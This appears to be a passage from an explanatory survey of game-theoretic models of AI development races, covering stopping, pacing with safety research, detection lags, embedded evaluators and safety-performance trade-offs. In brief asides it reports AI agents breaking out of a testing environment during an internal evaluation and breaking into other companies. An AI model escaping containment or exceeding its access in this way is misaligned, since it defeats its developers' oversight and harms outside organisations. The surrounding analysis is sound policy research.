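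Private doubts can have the opposite effect if each racer adds its own risk. In that version of the example, racing is always better when the risk from each racer is below 25%, and holding back is always better when it is above 33%. At 30%, both racing and restraint are equilibria if the risk is common knowledge. If developers instead have slightly inaccurate private estimates, they race when the risk is below about 28% and hold back when it is above that, so both hold back at 30%. Common knowledge would then make things worse by allowing them to race.

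These cutoffs shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Yildiz shows that the outcome depends on how accurate private estimates are compared with shared information. If the shared information is accurate enough, it can lead players to either equilibrium. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that with more players or actions, the outcome is still unique when the errors in private estimates are very small, but it may depend on fine details of those errors.

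Yildiz also describes a model in which conditions usually change a little but occasionally a lot. After a small change, players can often carry on as before because everyone expects the others to, but a large change may leave them only one reasonable choice. This suggests that a sudden accident could lead developers to hold back when the same evidence, arriving gradually, would not. But it would do so reliably only if, at some level of danger, holding back were the best choice whatever the rival did.

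### When firms can watch each other stop

Developers in these games choose at the same time. They would often avoid the problem if one could stop first and the other could see it. At a shared risk of 40%, a developer that sees its rival stop for good gets 0.75 by stopping too but only 0.60 by racing alone. The first developer can therefore stop, knowing that the second will follow.

Fudenberg and Koh build this possibility into a model of a race between two firms. Both advance their technology at the same constant speed until each chooses to stop permanently. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard of catastrophe depends only on the more advanced technology, and it never falls as that technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning profits. A catastrophe ends all profits. The firms know the hazard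 at every level of technology, and in the basic version they see each other's decisions immediately and have common knowledge that both are rational.

A firm whose rival has already stopped can keep its current profit for good by stopping too. If it continues scaling for another moment, it raises its future profits by some percentage but risks a catastrophe that would wipe them out. It should continue for as long as the percentage gain exceeds the risk. For example, a step that raises profits by 3% is worth taking at a 2% risk of catastrophe.

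This rule puts a ceiling on how far the technology advances. The ceiling is the first point at which the proportional gain from scaling no longer exceeds the hazard for two firms level with each other. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain, and that this gain falls relative to the hazard as the firm advances. Therefore, if only one firm is still active at the ceiling, it stops.

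If both firms are still active at the ceiling, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop immediately. The best a firm could hope for by continuing is that its rival's technology stays where it is and the danger ends as soon as the firm itself stops. Even then, by the definition of the ceiling, the extra profit wouldn't be worth the extra risk, so neither firm continues. In the July draft, Fudenberg and Koh describe the ceiling as the choice of a firm that keeps wrongly believing that its rival is about to stop.

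The race also can't end before the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm with such a rival a monopolist. The last active firm faces a rival at least as advanced as a monopolist's, so the firm's proportional gain is at least as large and it won't stop before that point. The two firms can't both stop earlier at the same moment, because a firm that expected its rival to stop would do better to continue for a while, when the rival could no longer respond.

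In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize. The proportional gain from scaling is 0.8 when the firms are level, and the hazard at technology level t is 0.2e^(0.4t). The ceiling is at t = 3.5, where the hazard reaches 0.8, and the floor is at t = 1.9.

The chance of a catastrophe is already 44% by the time the technology reaches the floor, and it is 78% by the ceiling. In one equilibrium of this example, both firms go to the ceiling. If they could commit to stopping together, they would choose t = 1.0, where the risk is 22%. They can't sustain this without a commitment, because each would want to continue if the other stopped there.

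A shared belief in greater danger restrains these firms. If the initial hazard is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling falls to 1.7 and the risk of reaching it falls from 78% to 63%. In Polborn's model, by contrast, greater pessimism often leaves the total risk unchanged. Stronger competition for shares raises these firms' ceiling.

### When a firm learns late that its rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still advancing. A firm that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped recently.

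In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the hazard is always 1 per unit of time, so a race that nobody stops ends in catastrophe after one unit on average. Advancing raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.25, and firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. Because the hazard exceeds the gain from the start, both firms would stop immediately if each could see whether the other had stopped. As a multiple of its current profit, a firm's payoff is 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race until catastrophe, and 0.74 if it stops alone and its rival never notices.

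If detection takes longer than 15 units of time on average, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain, but there are also equilibria in which both stop. If detection takes less than 15 units on average, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless a catastrophe happens first.

A delay of 15 units is surprisingly long, given that a catastrophe would arrive after one unit on average. A firm that stops first would have only about a 6% chance of its rival noticing before a catastrophe. It would still stop, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. Detection would have to be faster if racing were more profitable or firms were less patient, and could be slower if the hazard were greater.

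Even with fast detection, each firm would like the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gains an advantage during the delay and can then end the danger by stopping too. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. When detection is fast, a firm gains little by waiting, and every moment in which both continue harms both. The upper limit on the expected overshoot past the ceiling is therefore roughly proportional to the average delay, so making detection ten times faster cuts this limit to about a tenth.

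### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational and would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each firm might instead be a type that never stops, which they call "crazy". A firm that didn't believe in the danger might behave the same way, so doubts about whether a rival takes the danger seriously could have the same effect as doubts about its rationality.

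Call the probability that each firm is rational the level of trust. It is the same for both firms, and both know it. In the numerical example with an average detection delay of 2 units, there are three zones:

- Below 9% trust, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. Even two rational firms race forever, because each thinks the other is too unlikely to stop.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together immediately, but they may also race forever. Neither is willing to stop first on its own.
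- Above 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival is otherwise likely to keep racing. Rational firms can stop immediately, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls rapidly as trust grows.

The low-trust zone is worse than slow detection alone, because slow detection alone always leaves an equilibrium in which the firms stop. The boundaries are low in this example because stopping together is worth much more than racing.

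Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can leave the firms worse off. Suppose they have agreed to stop at the same moment. A firm that is unsure of its rival might keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. When detection is slow, this is dangerous, because the firm may have to race for a long time before it finds out. Faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, which undermines the agreement. It also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will notice sooner and stop too. But at some levels of trust, as detection gets faster, the agreement fails before stopping first becomes attractive enough to replace it.

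The table shows what happens in the example at a trust level of 8%.

| Average detection delay | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 3 units | They may stop together or race forever |
| 1 unit | They race forever in every equilibrium |
| 1/3 of a unit | They can stop immediately, and the chance that they race forever is at most 71% |

This problem matters little at 8% trust, because the chance that both firms are rational is below 1%, and if either firm never stops, a catastrophe is certain however good the monitoring is. With these numbers, faster detection does harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. But with a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1 and a discount rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas would put that range between about 57% and 70%. Partial improvements in monitoring could therefore do harm even between firms that mostly trust each other, especially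 when the danger only slightly outweighs the gain from scaling.

High trust protects only rational firms from each other. Even at 90% trust, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two firms will never stop. This fits Hassabis's remark that a pause would need the whole world to agree. Amodei is confident that he and Hassabis could work things out, but he has doubts about an agreement with China. The difference might reflect different levels of trust, different chances of detecting a violation, or both.

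### If firms could restart, or the danger outlasted development

The ceiling depends on the assumption that stopping is irreversible. The last active firm stops because it knows its rival's technology will never advance again. If firms could restart, restraint could become harder or easier. Stopping would be riskier if a rival could restart in secret, but a firm would also have less to lose by stopping first, because it could resume if its rival failed to follow.

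Fudenberg and Koh justify treating a stop as irreversible by pointing to the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure, and leave restarting for future work. This assumption seems to suit a firm that leaves the industry better than one that pauses. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 and released a much stronger model within two months. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the detection signal is always truthful, which rules out a rival that announces a pause and continues in secret, as a real one could.

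It matters even more whether the danger ends when development does. In an online appendix, Fudenberg and Koh assume the hazard stays at its highest level after both firms stop. Stopping then prevents the hazard from rising further but doesn't remove it. The ceiling becomes the point where the proportional gain from scaling falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it rises, and r is the discount rate.

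If the hazard is constant, λ′ is 0 and the firms have no reason to stop, however dangerous the technology is. In the example with the prize, λ′/(r + λ) stays below 0.4 while the gain for firms that are level is 0.8, so the ceiling at 3.5 disappears. A shared belief that existing systems will remain dangerous could encourage firms to continue, even with perfect observation and common knowledge.

The appendix also considers a hazard that grows with the number of active firms, so a firm that stops makes everyone safer even if its rival continues. The ceiling that Fudenberg and Koh can prove in this case depends on the hazard that a single active firm creates, because the last firm faces that hazard when it decides whether to stop. If each firm contributed half of the hazard in the example with the prize, the proven ceiling would rise from 3.5 to 5.2, though the firms might still stop earlier.

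## Can rivals hold development to the pace of safety research without an enforcer?

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can only stop for good. Most of the proposals that AI companies discussed in 2026 would instead let development continue, but no faster than safety research could handle. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written that September, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would keep to that pace without an enforcer. They can do so if racing is dangerous enough relative to its profits and each firm soon sees what the other has built. At moderate levels of danger, though, the same two firms could also race forever.

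### The debate on pacing the frontier

The employees' statement on pacing came out on July 28, 2026. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026), and it had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The AI Daily Brief listed the objections that followed: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

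Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and said that companies must slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and OpenAI's agents had just broken into other companies. He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and not as a halt to training. His plan had three steps: evaluators with employee-level access inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed about pacing and promised evaluators at OpenAI too, in a reply quoted in Reece's post *Pacing the Frontier*.

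Some people object that an AI company worried about safety could simply stop development. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, Anthropic's answer is that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Whether that is true depends on how the other laboratories would respond.

### Two firms and a moving threshold

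In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed eventually passes it. There is no risk of catastrophe while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a catastrophe can occur at any moment, at a rate that is either constant or grows with the firm's distance above the threshold. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits.

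Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB) per unit of time. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. Development costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always goes at full speed. What a pacing firm does depends on its position:

- If the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are level but already somewhat above it, both pause until safety research catches up. If they are far above it, they race forever, because the wait would cost too much.
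- A firm that is behind races until it draws level.
- A firm that is ahead makes the best reply to a rival that is catching up, which may mean slowing down to let it.

### How dangerous must racing be?

Take the simplest case, a constant hazard h above the threshold. A profit of 1 that grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k + h) to a firm with discount rate r. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β and they face the hazard, so racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h). If both pace along the threshold, profits grow at only g(α − β) but there is no hazard, so pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much when

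h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff, pacing cannot last. A firm that breaks away and races forever does at least as well as it would in a joint race, because its rival can't go faster than it would in that race.

A second cutoff determines whether racing can last. Suppose one firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g, the leader avoids the hazard for as long as it remains ahead, but it gives up growth of (1 − g)α and not just (1 − g)(α − β), since its rival does not slow down in return. It should slow down anyway if

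h > (1 − g)α.

Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so the gap exists only because a rival's progress hurts the other developer.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table uses these values and a discount rate of 3 to show what each course is worth, as a multiple of a firm's current profit rate. The column for pacing alone assumes a lead so large that the rival never catches up.

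| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

Suppose one unit of time is a decade. Firms then discount profits at 30% a year, and progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. They race if the hazard is below 5% a year, pace if it is above 10%, and may do either in between. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that self-interest might give little protection. At a hazard of 4% a year, firms that care only about profit would race despite a 33% chance of catastrophe within ten years.

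If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as the changing hazard does. If that value is R, the effective hazard is 1/R − (r − α + β).

The race breaks down when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. If one of two level firms slowed down, the other would be left in front and would then want to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh capture this by requiring each strategy to be a best reply from every possible position, including those the firms never reach. Under an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which they use for a later version of the model, two level firms can race at any hazard. The danger depends only on the firm in front, so if one firm is certain to keep racing, the other gains nothing by slowing down.

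This is also why their conclusion differs from Tan's, in which the size of a shared disaster cancels out. In their model, a leader can remove the danger by slowing down, at least for a while.

### Can one firm start?

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs. One firm is exactly on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. The leader races at once because it gets 0.3448 by doing so, compared with 0.3396 if it paces until its rival catches up and then has to race because the rival never slows down.

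That seems to support Anthropic's view of a unilateral pause. But the loss is only 1.5%, and the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. A leader in this position should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will respond. At a hazard of 0.6, the same leader should not slow down even if it is certain that its rival will respond, because it would lose more by giving up its lead than it could gain from joint pacing.

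AI companies have made conditional offers of this kind. Lawfare reports that one leading company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer resembles the pacing strategy, except that the company waits for the others to move first. If two companies both wait, they will stay in the racing equilibrium.

Rivals might solve this by talking, but competition law makes that harder. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from cooperating on safety even when the benefit is clear. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Antitrust suspicion has some basis, because cartels also rely on the threat of a fight to hold an agreement together, and pacing raises both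 firms' expected profits between the two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

### What makes pacing easier

A higher hazard favours pacing because it makes racing more dangerous. Faster safety research favours pacing because firms that pace then give up less growth. With the hazard held at 0.3, the firms in the example race when g = 0.5. At g = 0.8, the hazard cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the firms could either race or pace. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

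Safety research that moves almost as fast as development can always end the race if the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. It may not if the hazard starts at zero and equals κ times the distance above the threshold. In that case, when g is close to 1, racing firms pull away from safety research very slowly, so the danger of racing shrinks along with the reward for it. With the same α, β and discount rate, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that racing stops being an equilibrium above κ ≈ 7.5 when g = 0.5, and that this limit falls only to 4 as g approaches 1. If κ is 3, for instance, racing remains an equilibrium unless safety research fully matches the speed of development.

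Patience affects the cutoffs only when the hazard grows, because the worst of the danger then comes late in the race and impatient firms discount it. Reducing the discount rate from 3 to 2 would lower the limiting value of κ from 4 to 2.

### The threat of a renewed race

So far the firms have responded only to their current positions. They could also use a grim trigger, which means remembering any breach and responding by racing forever, as the countries do in the longer version of the RAND game. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this strategy sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every point. The result covers many kinds of profit function, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Under that condition, racing is a best reply to a rival that races, so the threat is credible.

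With the original profit function, a grim trigger sustains pacing at the same hazards as the pacing strategy, so remembering past breaches does not widen the range of hazards at which firms can pace. A firm that has briefly gone too fast under the pacing strategy can slow down, let its rival catch up and resume pacing, whereas a single breach under the grim trigger ends pacing for good. If firms could mistake an innocent result for a breach, one such mistake would also end pacing for good under the grim trigger.

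The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to this sort of self-policing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the penalty for a breach is the race that follows. That penalty can be enough to deter two firms, but it also endangers everyone else, whereas a government could fine a company without making the world more dangerous.

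Firms that can use memory might also prefer an arrangement more dangerous than pacing. Between the two cutoffs, if the hazard is constant and r + h is less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms alternate, one racing while the other waits, and both expect more profit than from pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this equilibrium exists at a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6. The turns in Fudenberg and Koh's construction keep getting longer, and with these numbers the leading firm passes the threshold in every turn, so a catastrophe is certain eventually.

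Two further results limit the effect of memory. First, when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms are impatient enough, every equilibrium that starts with both firms on the threshold is a permanent race. For α = 2 and β = 1, firms are impatient enough if the discount rate and the effective hazard add up to more than 5. Second, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe by any given date from a minimum payoff that each firm is guaranteed. A firm can always pause and leave its rival in front, and the rival has its own reason to limit the danger because it also loses everything in a catastrophe. The derivation requires g to be above one half and r to be above α.

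### Progress that rivals cannot see

Because AI companies use models internally before releasing them, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a capability and deploying it. They assume that a capability brings profit and danger, and becomes visible to rivals, only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore has L units of time before its rival can respond. By then it leads by L(1 − g), and it keeps that lead permanently because neither firm can exceed full speed.

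In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4. Breaking away would be worth 0.345 with no lag and more as the lag grows, up to 0.417 if the rival never finds out. It becomes as valuable as pacing at a lag of about 0.61. In the version where a unit is a decade, pacing can therefore survive a lag of about six years at a hazard of 9% a year, but only 32 months at 7.5% and 11 months at 6%. If profits, dangers and research all moved ten times faster, these limits would be ten times shorter.

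The lag matters less outside the middle range. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even if the lag is tiny. At or above the upper cutoff, each firm is willing to pace even against a rival it cannot observe, although both firms racing is also a Nash equilibrium.

In July 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's testing environment during an internal evaluation, which casts doubt on the assumption that undeployed models are harmless. If undeployed models are dangerous too, a firm that secretly cheats faces the danger before it earns anything. That makes cheating less tempting, but a rival can also be at risk without knowing it.

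### What evaluators can disclose

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. This would shorten or remove the lag. A month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this unpublished information and publish their conclusions.

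The first major test came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is close to what a rival would need to know. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this confidential information could help other developers move faster.

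For pacing to work in the model, a rival needs to know how much progress a company has made, but not the methods it used. An evaluator could in principle certify that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing those methods. The rival would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and METR's report shows how much judgement is involved. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. In the model, by contrast, capability is a single number that a rival observes without error once a firm deploys it.

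### If nobody knows where the threshold is

Firms in the model know exactly how much capability is safe. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks real developers have nothing like this knowledge. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares them to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He first likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He thinks the driver needs to stop the car.

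An unknown threshold makes pacing harder to sustain and less beneficial. His objection can be added to the model by assuming that firms sometimes misjudge the threshold, so pacing carries a constant hazard of its own. The cutoffs then apply to the difference between the hazards of racing and pacing. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 10% a year, suppose racing carries a hazard of 9%. If pacing carries 5%, the difference is 4%, and the firms race. If pacing carries 3%, the difference is 6%, and the firms can still pace, but they face a 26% chance of catastrophe within ten years.

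Häggström's remedy, stopping altogether, has a drawback in the model too. Two level firms that are above the threshold at a hazard of 9% a year will wait for safety research to catch up if that takes no more than about 15 months, but would rather race if it takes longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, calls stopping altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

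### If safety research needs capable models

In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, but Amodei's first essay implies that safety research depends partly on capabilities. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares studying alignment in them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a complete pause might leave the threshold below the level of existing systems. This would be less of a problem with pacing, because development would continue.

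The top speed of development isn't fixed either. An article in Noahpinion reads the July statement as implying that companies are close to fully automating AI research. Suppose automation doubled full speed from 1 to 2 while safety research continued at 0.5. Firms that pace would then give up 1.5 units of capability growth per unit of time instead of 0.5, and both cutoffs would triple, to 1.5 and 3 in the constant-hazard example. At a hazard of 0.9, where pacing had been possible, firms would now only race.

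The same arithmetic supports legal speed limits, even ones too weak to guarantee safety. If a law cut the top speed from 1 to 0.7, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms would gain less by breaking away from each other. Amodei's second essay proposes such a limit, a compulsory wait before a company may use a new frontier model to help build better ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, and that it has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks.

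A national law would leave foreign rivals free to race, at least at first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* still suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

### If the firms are unequal

In the main model, both firms are equally fast and profit equally from progress. When their profits differ, both must still be willing to pace, so the outcome depends on the firm with more to gain from racing. If one firm has α = 3 instead of 2, its lower cutoff is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. At a hazard of 0.9, that firm races even though its rival would pace.

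A large lead also makes joint pacing harder to reach. The leader has to let its rival catch up first, and the bigger the lead, the longer that takes and the more the leader gives up. In the yearly version of the example, a leader on the threshold slows down at a hazard of 9% a year only if its lead is less than about 35 months of full-speed progress. At 6% a year, the limit is about 5 months.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. He takes this as a reason not to leave pacing to the industry. Amodei thinks a leading company can help by drawing others towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this benefit doesn't justify the acceleration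 if even the best company's practices are far from adequate.

Leads matter even more between countries. According to Axios, American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while the two countries negotiate. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the lead disappears because the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. A country that wants both pacing and a permanent lead would need some way to slow its rival, or a rival that agreed to stay behind.

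## Does easier alignment produce more safety, or only more speed?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, safety research advances at a fixed speed and takes none of the firms' resources, but real safety work uses computing power, staff and time that a developer could have used to try to win the race. If alignment became easier, a developer could make its AI safer at the same performance, or more capable at the same risk. In most models, developers do some of each. In a few, they use the whole improvement to go faster, and the race becomes more dangerous than before.

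Economists call the available combinations of safety and performance the safety-performance trade-off. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what a developer gives up to build an aligned AI instead of an equally useful unaligned one. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), this is often performance. Models of the trade-off usually assume that developers increase safety in whatever way sacrifices the least performance, though Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that real developers may not.

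*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that competition between rival states drives spending on alignment to the lowest workable level when alignment slows the growth of capabilities. But the states in that model care more about relative capability than about safety. Developers who expect to suffer in a catastrophe themselves have a reason to keep spending on alignment, so the question is how much they would spend.

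### Splitting compute between safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power, or compute, at a price r per unit. Each divides its compute between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. These produce

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α / p^θ.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety level s is the odds that it avoids causing a catastrophe, so s = 5 means it has a five in six chance of avoiding one. In the main version, any developer can cause a catastrophe, so the outcome is safe only if all of them avoid doing so. The winner gets 1, the losers get 0, and each developer loses d if there is a catastrophe. Each developer also pays for its compute.

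Two parameters, A and θ, represent alignment difficulty. When A is high, a given amount of compute produces a lot of safety. When θ is high, stronger systems are harder to make safe, since a 1% rise in performance lowers s by about θ%. If θ is negative, better performance makes safety easier.

Jensen and colleagues find the equilibrium by computer. The program starts from a guess, calculates each developer's best reply to the others, and repeats this until no developer's choice changes. They then test each general claim at many combinations of parameters, so their results are patterns found in those tests rather than proven theorems.

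The model is simple enough to solve by hand for two identical developers with θ = 0, α = β = 1/2 and B = d = r = 1, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5. Let σ be the chance that both avoid a catastrophe.

- Buying 1% more performance compute raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.125 percentage points, which is worth 0.00125σ. The cost is X_p/100, so X_p = σ/8.
- Buying 1% more safety compute raises σ by a proportion of 0.5%/(1 + s). Avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1.5 on average, half a prize plus the loss of 1 that the developer escapes. This gives X_s = 0.75σ/(1 + s).

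Putting the second result into s = A√X_s, with σ = s²/(1 + s)², gives (1 + s)³ = 0.75A².

At A = 17, s is about 5. Each developer spends half its compute on safety, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 69%. If a breakthrough doubled A to 34 and neither developer changed its spending, that chance would rise to 83%. In the new equilibrium it would rise only to 80%, because each developer would cut its safety compute by 27% and buy 15% more compute for performance. Neither would benefit from the extra performance, since each would still win half the time.

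The developers lose much more of the benefit when performance makes safety harder. The second row of the table shows the same exercise with θ = 2 and a breakthrough that doubles A from 2 to 4.

| θ | Chance of avoiding catastrophe before | After, with unchanged spending | After, in equilibrium | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 83% | 80% | 19% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% | 90% | 67% |

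At θ = 2 the developers raise their performance compute by about 53%, and the resulting stronger systems are harder to make safe. Easier alignment still produces more safety here, but how alignment becomes easier matters a great deal. A breakthrough that lowered θ would also weaken the link between performance and danger, whereas one that raised A would not.

### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Compute has become much cheaper over time, and governments can influence its price. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, a higher price makes the outcome safer if and only if θ exceeds α/β, because multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). Cheaper compute therefore helps if safety keeps up with performance as developers grow, and hurts if it falls behind. In the example with θ = 0 and A = 17, halving the price raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe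 from 69% to 75%. With θ = 2 and A = 2, it lowers the chance from 88% to 87%.

Their next result is that a large enough discount for only one developer makes a catastrophe arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend its cheap compute on safety. A small discount may make a catastrophe more likely by intensifying the race. The result assumes that the prize is fixed, which matters because a developer that wanted more performance for its own sake would not turn all of its advantage into safety.

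If the developers differ in how well they turn compute into performance, which one it is better to subsidise modestly depends on θ. When θ is high, subsidising the more productive developer does less harm because it widens that developer's lead and relieves the pressure on it, though in the example that Jensen and colleagues plot, giving no subsidy is safest. When θ is low and both developers can cause a catastrophe, subsidising the less productive one is better, because otherwise it falls further behind and cuts corners.

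The last of the four results is about developers who disagree. Suppose one developer knows that the true value of A is 10, while the other thinks A is higher and alignment therefore easier. Each knows what the other believes, and neither changes its mind. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more cautious developer is reliably safer only if the disagreement is large enough and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If the disagreement is moderate, subsidising the developer that underestimates the problem can be safer. A subsidy to the cautious developer may push its rival to take more risk to catch up, while the cautious developer compromises less on safety when its rival gets the money.

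The same difficulty arises if being cautious means fearing a catastrophe more (a higher d). For many parameter values, subsidising the less fearful developer is then safer. These results apply to developers that value safety because it protects their winnings, and a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising policy. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

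### Waiting until the technology is safer

Developers can also gain safety by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology is at level 1, 2 or 3 and has some chance of rising a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the strongest version its knowledge allows, or, from level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A deployment may win the race, cause a catastrophe for both states, or fail, in which case the race goes on. At level 3, a state can win without risk. The payoffs follow the same pattern as in the 2013 model, and e again stands for enmity.

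The severity of the trade-off is the strongest version's risk minus the weaker version's. In one example, e is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% risk, and each state has a 25% chance per period of learning more. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The table gives the safest equilibrium at each level of risk, with the overall chance of catastrophe that the example's numbers imply.

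| Risk of the strongest version | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 17% | Strongest version | Deploys | Strongest version | 18% |
| About 17% to 20% | Weaker version | Waits | Strongest version | 9% to 10% |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Weaker version | 4% |

Safety research that reduced the risk of the strongest version from 22% to 16% would raise the overall risk from 4% to 17%, because both states, which had been waiting, would now deploy at once. Even a reduction to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, would leave the overall risk at about 5%, slightly higher than when the technology was most dangerous.

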